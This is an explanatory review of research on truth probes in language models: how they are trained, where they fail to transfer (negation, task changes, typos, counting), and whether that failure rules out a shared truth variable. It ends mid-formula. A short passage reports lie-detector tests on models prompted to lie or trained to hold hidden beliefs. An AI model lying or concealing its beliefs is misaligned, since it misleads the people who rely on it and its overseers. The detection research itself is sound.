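# Does the failure of truth probes to generalize show that language models have no single belief representation?

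## What is a truth probe, and what would a single belief representation be?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. While processing a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers that carry a lot of information about the sentence, such as whether its subject is plural. A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict from those numbers whether the sentence is true. Truth probes do well on simple statements like those they were trained on, such as "Paris is in France", but often do much worse on other kinds. Some researchers infer that the model has no single internal marker for what it takes to be true. Others think the marker may well exist and that the probes have failed to isolate it.

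### Activations and the final token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If every word and the full stop take one token each, "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens and produces 256 activations.

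Poulis and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, apply the probe to the activation at the full stop. Information flows only from left to right, so the activation for "Paris" contains nothing about "France", which comes later. The full stop comes last, so its activation can contain information from the whole sentence.

An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports this choice. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then ran it again, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding activation from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacements in three places pushed the answer towards "TRUE": at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name presumably encode which city it is, and those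 at the end of the prompt encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the activations at the end of the statement encode whether the statement is true.

The choice of layer is less settled. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities in fairly early layers, but could separate true from false sums only in much later ones.

### Training and scoring a probe

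Write *a* for the activation. A linear probe consists of a vector of weights *w*, as long as *a*, and a single number *b*. It gives each statement a score:

score = *w*·*a* + *b*

Here *w*·*a* is the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". To find *w* and *b*, researchers run statements with known truth values through the model and store the activations. The most common method, logistic regression, converts each score *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and chooses *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark prefer a simpler method, in which *w* is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Neither method changes the language model, and the probe receives only the activations, not the text.

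Geometrically, *w* is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score depends on how far along the arrow an activation lies. This arrow is called the *truth direction*. The name slightly overstates what training guarantees, which is only that the arrow fits the labels. Probes can also be more flexible, non-linear classifiers, but high accuracy from a non-linear probe is weaker evidence about the language model, because non-linear probes tend to be better at memorising labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the evidence for this, from experiments in which researchers assigned labels at random so that a probe could succeed only by memorising.

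The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Four statements and three imaginary probes are enough to show how it works:

| Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokyo is in France (false) | −2 | −1 | 3 |
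| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two true and two false statements make four pairs of one true and one false statement. Probe A scores the true statement higher in all four pairs, probe B in two, and probe C in none.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe's scores don't help rank true statements above false ones, whereas an AUROC near 0 means that the scores separate the two cleanly but rank the false statements higher. Reversing the sign of every score would therefore make probe C perfect but leave probe B at 0.5. Poulis and colleagues got values near 0 when they tested early-layer probes for plain city statements on the negated versions.

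AUROC also doesn't depend on *b*, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. This helps when the surrounding text changes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that just formatting a statement as part of a chat shifts the overall level of a probe's scores. A fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" could then fail even if the ranking stayed the same.

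### Transfer, and why it matters

A *domain* is a class of statements or tasks grouped by subject or kind, such as city locations or arithmetic. The *context* is the text around a statement, such as instructions, an assigned role or earlier conversation. *Transfer* is how well a probe trained in one domain or context works in another. It can be surprisingly good. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. Its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to the same statements.

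Transfer matters because researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth they already know, but a probe is useful for statements whose truth they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates, recommends one and gives its reasons. An employer would like to know whether those were the real reasons, but can't check directly. The same goes for contested questions in economics or physics. Using a probe in any of these cases requires transfer. There is some reason to trust the result if the model represents truth the same way in every subject. But if the representation varies by subject, a probe that is very accurate on cities and sums could be worthless in the interview, with no sign that it had failed.

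### Where truth probing came from

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even where human evaluators could not judge a model's output, so they used no labels. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction along which the two versions received probabilities that added up to 1, with a further penalty to stop the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. It could not determine which end of the direction meant "true", so for each test set Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels. They wrote 6,084 true and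 false sentences on six topics, trained a small non-linear network on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, and reached an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Both teams relied heavily on transfer in interpreting their methods. Because their method carried over between unrelated tasks, Burns and colleagues suggested that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell held out a topic so that their classifier would have to extract the model's "internal belief".

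In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later described settings in which label-free methods pick out a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expected it to remain hard to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

Azaria and Mitchell's intuition was that a model trained to predict text might encode truth because doing so helps prediction. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that this is a misconception from the past, which is easier to predict if the model has represented the sentence as false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer model in which this happens. In its training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false.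 The model first memorises individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, learns to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, which improves its predictions of later tokens. This shows one way a truth signal can arise, but not whether a large model trained on ordinary text ends up with one such signal or many.

### Four claims about truth in a model

People who say that a model "represents truth" may have any of four things in mind:

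1. Truth can be decoded within a domain.
2. One decoding rule works across domains and contexts.
3. The model computes one variable for truth and uses it.
4. That variable is a belief.

Success within a single domain supports only a modest claim. Suppose we train a probe on statements about cities, leaving out "Paris is in France", and it then scores that statement above "Paris is in Japan". This shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in statements about cities. That something might be truth, or it might be what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", since "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Japan".

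A *decoding rule* is the whole procedure that turns an activation into a reading of true or false, including which layer and token to look at and which sign counts as true. A single rule that works across domains and contexts must handle "Paris is in France" as well as "Paris is not in Japan", where the wording has changed, and "37 + 15 = 52", where the subject has. It must also work when the prompt begins by assigning the model a role. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a rule whose sign has to be flipped for some subjects is two rules. The intended range of cases also matters. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about a linear direction is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A claim that a model has one truth direction is hard to test without these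 details.

Subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones gives a difference for each domain and context. The *shared component* is the part of this difference that is the same in every domain and context. The *context-specific component* is the part that appears only in some of them or reverses in others. In a toy model with two-number activations, the difference might be (1, 2) for plain city statements and (1, −2) for negated ones. The shared component is then (1, 0), and the context-specific component is (0, 2) for the plain statements and (0, −2) for the negated ones. Researchers train a *pooled probe* on examples from many domains together, usually hoping to capture the shared component and average out the rest.

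Even if one rule reads truth everywhere, the model might not use what the rule picks up. Belinkov stresses that probes in general reveal a correlation between activations and a property, and that the property may play no part in the model's predictions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. For example, they could push the activation for "Paris is in France" towards the false end and see whether the model stops answering "TRUE" and whether it stops recommending euros to someone packing for Paris. In practice, a direction that decodes truth well may not be one the model uses to answer. In steering experiments, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that pushing activations along a direction that decoded truth across many domains slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one domain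 improved them.

Whether the variable is a belief is a further question, which role-playing helps illustrate. A model told to play a mapmaker who is convinced that Paris is in Japan will probably output that Paris is in Japan. If the variable still marks "Paris is in France" as true, one interpretation is that the model believes one thing and says another. If the variable changes, perhaps the belief has changed, or perhaps the variable only ever tracked what fits the text so far. Sturgeon and colleagues ran similar experiments with historical characters and found that role prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on truth-probe scores. They use "belief" only as a working shorthand for what they measure, and concede that their probes may respond to something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

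A *single belief representation* is one internal variable that marks what the model takes to be true on any subject. One decoding rule can read it across subjects, and the model uses it. A probe's success within a single domain is not enough to show that a model has such a variable.

Failed transfer bears directly only on the claim that one decoding rule works across domains and contexts. If a probe trained on statements about cities gets an AUROC of 0.5 on sums, a different probe may still decode the truth of the sums perfectly. A common rule may also exist, because, as Ying and colleagues point out, training may have missed a general direction that is there. Concluding that the model has no shared variable therefore takes further argument. Even if that conclusion were right, the model could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would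 have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

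## Where do truth probes fail, and how badly?

Truth probes have failed after changes to a statement's wording, the task, or the number of steps needed to check the statement. Sometimes the probe does no better than guessing, and sometimes it ranks false statements above true ones. Some results only look like failed transfer.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran the best-known test. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, training each probe on six sets of simple, mostly affirmative sentences and testing it on a seventh. The sets covered subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. They then negated some of these sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit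 the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing at random, since about half of the negated sentences were true.

Accuracy clearly below 50% means the probe must have tended to score false negated statements above true ones. If negation had only shifted every score up or down, leaving the cut-off in the wrong place, the probe would have called nearly everything true or nearly everything false, and would have been right about half the time.

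Adding some negations to the training data did not fix the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all seven affirmative sets plus 550 negated sentences about companies. This training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence, as well as negation in another subject, but the probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly. When they trained on the negated facts instead and tested on the negated company sentences, accuracy was 57% to 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in even slightly different ones. They also rebuilt Burns and colleagues' label-free method and applied it to sentences paired with their negations. Its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when the better sign is chosen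 afterwards.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the language model, rather than the probe, was responsible for these failures. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated sentences about the same topic, using eight Llama models. In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models.

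This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the model, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. The Llama-3.1 models also differ from the Llama-2 models in training as well as size.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. The AUROC near 0 that Poulis and colleagues got for negated city statements came from layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, apparently because early layers represent truth and the presence of "not" together. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements well. Bao and colleagues probed only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In the two 8B models, this was layer 12 or 13, not far past the range where the ranking was inverted. In Llama-2-7B, the model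 that did worst, only one topic had a clear peak by this measure, so it gave little guidance on which layer to choose.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on negated sentences and tested them on other negated sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was about the same as for the plain versions. The activations for negated sentences therefore contain information about truth, at least in that model, even though a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can misclassify negated ones.

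### Judging statements and judging answers

Researchers often cite results from two kinds of probe as a single body of evidence. A *statement probe* predicts whether a sentence in the model's input is true. An *answer probe* predicts whether an answer the model produced is correct. All the negation experiments above used statement probes. Much of the evidence that probes fail to generalize across tasks comes from answer probes, and Poulis and colleagues explicitly distinguish that work from their own.

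Suppose a model mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that detects what the model believes should give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score. But researchers train an answer probe to give the model's answer "Sydney" a low score, because the answer is wrong. To succeed, the answer probe has to find something that distinguishes the model's mistakes from its correct answers, such as signs of uncertainty. Those signs might well look different in a history quiz and in a maths problem, even if the model represents truth the same way in both.

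Statement probes have a milder version of this problem, since their labels also come from the world rather than from the model. Researchers limit it by choosing facts that the model almost certainly knows, such as the location of Paris. They can't do the same for answer probes, which need examples of the model's own mistakes.

### From one task to another

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2025) trained answer probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets. The probes transferred between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks of different kinds, according to a summary by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Correctness Is a Direction*, 2026). Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

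Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets: four of general questions, one of biology and two of arithmetic and maths word problems. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and Azizian and colleagues trained a linear answer probe on each dataset. They then compared the probes' weight vectors by their cosine similarity:

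cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁·*w*₂ / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

The cosine between two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of general questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between the two. The biology and maths probes were the least similar to the others. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in an activation a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

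"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a weak but real overlap. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so differences in cosine account for only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred.

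More varied training data did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes and a non-linear system with 16 small networks also did much worse. A probe trained on all seven tasks came close to the specialised probes, but adding up the seven specialised weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues took this as a sign that the seven directions barely interfere with one another.

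These failures would matter in practice. On the held-out task, a probe accepted 34% of the model's wrong answers on average, and in the worst fifth of cases it accepted at least 69%. A more cautious way of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

Armstrong and colleagues found low cosines between the directions for three tasks in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their set-up was closer to statement probing, since the models read candidate answers supplied by the researchers. The tasks were school science questions, high-school biology questions, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers found each task's direction by subtracting averages, much as Marks and Tegmark do, usually from 50 questions. No two directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

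They also tested how well the science direction picked out correct answers on other tasks, compared with simply choosing the answer that the model found most probable. The figures are gains in percentage points:

| Tested on | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
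| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The biology results are a reason to interpret cosines cautiously. In Qwen 1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. The biology direction produced no gain. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small number of biology examples, which made that direction noisy. Noise also lowers cosines, so part of the apparent separation between science and biology may come from poor measurement.

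The heavy losses on HellaSwag are not very informative about truth, because the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a passage, and that continuation is no truer than the others. The large gap on TruthfulQA is more informative, though some of it could come from quirks of the benchmark, where the correct choice is sometimes a non-answer such as "I have no comment".

Other experiments found better transfer between tasks. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets that ranged from city locations to the sentiment of reviews. It compared each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy of probes trained on that dataset. Of the probes in middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the probes trained on the dataset, and the best recovered an average of 92.8%. These percentages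 make transfer look slightly better than it was, because guessing also recovers much of the accuracy. If the comparison probe is right 90% of the time, recovering 80% means being right 72% of the time, and guessing between two answers would already recover 56%. Even so, the best probes transferred far too well for the datasets to have nothing in common.

Bao and colleagues had some success using probes trained on simple affirmative and negated sentences to judge answers to questions. About 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe classed as true. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, these probes generally separated correct from incorrect answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This would be a strange result if each task had an entirely separate truth direction.

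### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller and colleagues altered the form of statements while trying to keep their meaning. They added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

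On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text more unusual. Translation also lowered AUROC, even though it didn't measurably raise perplexity.

Haller and colleagues trained the probes on altered statements and tested them on statements altered in the same way, so this was not a test of transfer. They argue that we can learn more about the model this way, because unfamiliar inputs can't explain a probe's failure after such training. On their account, the truth of the statement has become harder to find in the activations themselves.

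If a model can no longer tell whether a garbled statement is true, a probe has nothing to find. Haller and colleagues repeated one test using only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the decline was about as steep. However, the model had answered the original questions, not the garbled ones. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether the garbled statements were correct, its answers got worse too, which suggests that the model itself was less able to tell which ones were true.

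On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, Llama 3.1 70B's probes deteriorated faster than those of any other model, but its own answers deteriorated much more slowly. So the model could probably still correctly classify many altered statements that its probes could not. Haller and colleagues chose the layer for each probe using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If the model needs more layers to process unusual text, the information about truth may have appeared in a later layer than the one probed.

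### Statements that take more steps to check

Poulis and colleagues kept the knowledge required the same and varied the amount of work. They built two ladders of tasks, one from facts about cities and one from arithmetic. The examples here are all true:

| Task | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Osaka is in Japan. |
| F1 | One fact, negated | Osaka is not in Peru. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Osaka is in Japan and Lima is in Peru. |
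| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Japan: Osaka, Tokyo. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Japan: Oslo, Osaka, Lima, Tokyo, Cairo. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Japan and 1 in Peru: Oslo, Osaka, Lima, Tokyo, Cairo, Rome. |
| A1 | One operation | 24 + 18 = 42 |
| A2 | Two operations | (24 + 18) − 5 = 37 |
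| A3 | Three operations | (24 + 18) / (9 − 3) = 7 |

Poulis and colleagues first trained and tested probes on the same task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers. For F4 and F5, as for arithmetic, truth became readable only in later layers, and less clearly on the harder tasks. The best AUROC was about 1.0 for F3 but only about 0.75 for F4. To locate the drop, they varied the length of the list and found that nearly all of it came between two cities and three. With two cities, the model can just check whether both are in the country, as in F2, but with three it may have to count.

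Transfer broke down at about the same place. Probes trained on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 after the early layers, but much less well on the counting tasks. Training on a harder task didn't help, since a probe trained on F3 got an AUROC of about 0.6 on F4. In arithmetic, probes trained on A1 did worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and a probe trained on A2 reached only about 0.65 on A3. Adding an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct did not make probes transfer well to the counting tasks. Poulis and colleagues found the same limit in all four models they tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

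An AUROC of 0.6 on F4 is less dramatic than it looks, because even a probe trained on F4 reached only 0.75. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score was therefore there before transfer. Poulis and colleagues suggest that truth directions work mainly when the model can check a statement by recall, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. But they did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and a small model may be unable to count cities by the final token without writing anything down. In that case, the model would have no judgment about the statement's truth for the probe to detect.

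### How the failures compare

Only the negation experiments produced inverted transfer. Most of the other failures were partial or close to chance:

| Shift | Source and model | Result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative to negated facts | Levinstein and Herrmann; LLaMA 30B | Accuracy falls from 81–83% to 37–41% | Partly inverted |
| The same, with other negations in training | Levinstein and Herrmann; LLaMA 30B | Accuracy of 53–60% | Near chance |
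| Affirmative to negated city statements, layers 4–10 | Poulis and colleagues; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AUROC near 0 | Inverted, but gone by the middle layers |
| Affirmative to negated statements, six topics | Bao and colleagues; eight Llama models | AUROC above 0.5 on anything from no topics to all six | Depends on the model |
| One question-answering task to another, model's own answers | Azizian and colleagues; three models | Good between similar tasks, large drops elsewhere | Mostly partial |
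| Science questions to TruthfulQA, supplied answers | Armstrong and colleagues; three models of 1–2B | Gain of 5–13 points, against 38–45 for TruthfulQA's own direction | Partial |
| Counting over two cities to counting over five | Poulis and colleagues; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AUROC of about 0.6, against 0.75 without transfer | Near chance |
| Two-step to three-step arithmetic | Poulis and colleagues; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AUROC of about 0.65 | Weak, but above chance |
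| Typos, word order, translation | Haller and colleagues; ten models | True and false become harder to separate | Not a test of transfer |

All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outside researchers need access to a model's activations. Most are small or mid-sized, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The largest have 70 billion, and their results conflict. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did best in Bao and colleagues' negation test, but Llama 3.1 70B had the most fragile probes in Haller and colleagues' test on simple sentences.

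Lie detection, a related problem, has been tested on much larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both activation probes did much worse on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs through training than on prompted lies.

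## Does failed transfer show that there is no shared truth variable?

The simplest argument from failed transfer has two premises:

1. If a model had one variable for truth, a probe that reads truth in one domain would also read it in others.
2. Probes that read truth in one domain often fail in others.
3. So the model has no single variable for truth.

If a shared truth variable would make probes transfer, and probes fail to transfer, then there is no shared truth variable. There is plenty of evidence that probes fail to transfer. The first premise is weaker, because a probe can miss a variable that is there.

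A more careful version treats separate encodings as the best explanation of many failures:

1. Probes fail between many pairs of tasks, and mostly succeed between tasks that call for similar skills.
2. Separate encodings for different kinds of task would produce this pattern.
3. If the real problem were narrow training data or overly simple probes, then more varied data or more flexible probes should fix it, and they don't.
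4. So models probably encode truth separately for different kinds of task.

This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't assume that probes would always transfer if there were a shared variable. To weaken it, we need another explanation that predicts the same pattern.

### Who concludes what

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from their negation experiments that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth at all, and they faulted the methods. Ying and colleagues list them, not quite accurately, among the researchers who argue that models encode several notions of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann called the question of whether language models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter". They also argued against ruling out belief because a model only predicts the next word, since tracking truth might help it do that. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein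 counted differences between truth directions as only "weak evidence against uniformity".

Orgad and colleagues went further, concluding that models have no "single unified mechanism" for truthfulness. They used ten datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their answer probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they weren't trained on, which could suggest a shared signal, but the transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that used only the probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer. Orgad and colleagues inferred that the probes were mostly picking up information already available in the output, such as how confident the model was.

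Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 in case the signal had reversed. This scoring favored the idea of a shared direction, which makes the poor results more striking. However, a model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a shared truth variable could affect both. The probe and the baseline would then succeed on the same questions, and the probe would add little. Orgad and colleagues also found that, in nearly all datasets, the signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the words that gave the answer. They thought this hinted at a general mechanism, but not at a shared encoding of truth across datasets.

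Azizian and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion, that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". They also did the most to rule out other explanations, by testing mixtures of tasks, weighted sums of probes and more flexible probes. They plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, with only a secondary difference between correct and incorrect answers. The plot adds little to the argument, because activations have to encode what a question is about, and a model could represent biology and arithmetic very differently while still marking truth the same way in both.

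### A shared variable that a probe misses

Suppose that a model's activations contain two signals about truth, one that is the same in every context and one that reverses when the context changes:

*a* = τ·*s* + τ·*p*·*c*

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 in one context and −1 in the other. The shared component *s* and the context-specific component *c* are perpendicular vectors with lengths 1 and 1.5. This model has a shared truth variable by construction, since *s*·*a* equals τ in both contexts.

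Now train a probe only where *p* = +1, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The averages are *s* + *c* for true statements and −(*s* + *c*) for false ones, so the probe's direction is *s* + *c*. Its scores are:

- where *p* = +1: (*s* + *c*)·τ(*s* + *c*) = τ(1 + 2.25) = 3.25τ
- where *p* = −1: (*s* + *c*)·τ(*s* − *c*) = τ(1 − 2.25) = −1.25τ

The probe labels every example correctly in the context it was trained in and every example incorrectly in the other. If we train it on equal numbers of examples from both contexts, *c* cancels out of the averages, so the probe's direction is *s* and it labels every example correctly in both.

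The result depends on how long *c* is compared with *s*:

| Length of *c* | Score where *p* = +1 | Score where *p* = −1 | AUROC where *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25τ | 0.75τ | 1 |
| 1 | 2τ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.25τ | −1.25τ | 0 |

A probe can therefore transfer perfectly, be useless or give inverted results while the shared variable stays the same. According to Ying and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failures with a two-dimensional model of this kind.

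A few examples from the second context are not enough to fix the probe. If a fraction *q* of the training data comes from that context, the probe's direction is *s* + (1 − 2*q*)*c*, and the probe stays inverted until *q* passes about 28%. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 mostly affirmative training sentences, or roughly 3%. Their probes were non-linear, so the 28% threshold doesn't carry over, but the calculation makes it less surprising that the addition didn't help much.

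Most of the failures between tasks were partial, and a variant of the example produces those too. Take seven tasks, each with its own local component of length 1.5, at right angles to *s* and to all the others. The activation for a statement in task *i* is then τ(*s* + *c*ᵢ), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The same method of training gives these results on the seventh task:

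| Probe | AUROC on task 7 |
|---|---|
| Trained on task 7 | 0.99 |
| Trained on one other task | 0.78 |
| Trained on all six other tasks | 0.89 |
| Using *s* alone | 0.92 |

The directions for any two tasks have a cosine of only 0.31. Transfer is mediocre, and a probe trained on six tasks does worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six separate probes does better than 0.89. Azizian and colleagues found the same pattern and took it as evidence against a universal truth direction, but here it occurs even though a shared variable is present throughout. The specialised probe does better because it can use both the shared component and the local one, while probes trained on other tasks can use only the shared one.

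A better test is whether a probe trained on the other six tasks does better than chance on the seventh. Without *s*, it would do no better than chance. Azizian and colleagues' probes did better, accepting an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones on the held-out tasks. The tasks therefore shared something, so "irreconcilable" seems too strong, although what they shared might have been a sign of confidence rather than truth.

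None of this shows that real models contain an *s*. In the example with two contexts, we could equally well describe the activations as having two separate truth directions, *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*. We can't tell from failed transfer which description is better.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Even with perfect data from many domains, a probe might learn something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to training a classifier to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand, and then misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

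In principle, the solution is to photograph some cows on beaches. This is harder for truth, because researchers need statements that they can label with confidence. They can't use "We are morally responsible for our choices" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". The statements that remain are nearly all settled, uncontroversial and easy to look up, so a probe could score well by detecting any of these properties:

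- The statement is true and contains no negation.
- It is true and easy to verify online.
- It is true and commonly believed.
- The scientific community accepts it.
- A particular person believes it.

Better datasets can rule out some of these. Adding negated sentences deals with the first, and adding popular misconceptions would help with the third. But separating truth from scientific acceptance would require true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can supply a list of those. Mistakes in the labels add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's data labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is a textbook simplification. A probe for "appears in textbooks" would match that label, while a probe for truth might not.

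A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a property that coincided with truth in its training data, rather than truth itself. Its failure is then evidence about that property, which weakens the argument against a shared truth variable. We can sometimes work out what the property was. For example, a probe for "true and contains no negation" would be right about half the time on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's first set of probes did worse than that, so they must have learned something else, perhaps a feature that responds only partly to the word "not".

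The same objection applies to probes that succeed. A probe might work in every domain we can check because it detects what most people believe, and we would find out only by testing it on a question where most people are wrong.

### Why consistency is not enough

Burns and colleagues avoid the labelling problem with a label-free method that relies on consistency: if a statement is true, its negation is false. They expected few other features in a language model to have this property.

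Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can have it. In symbols, the method minimises

(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

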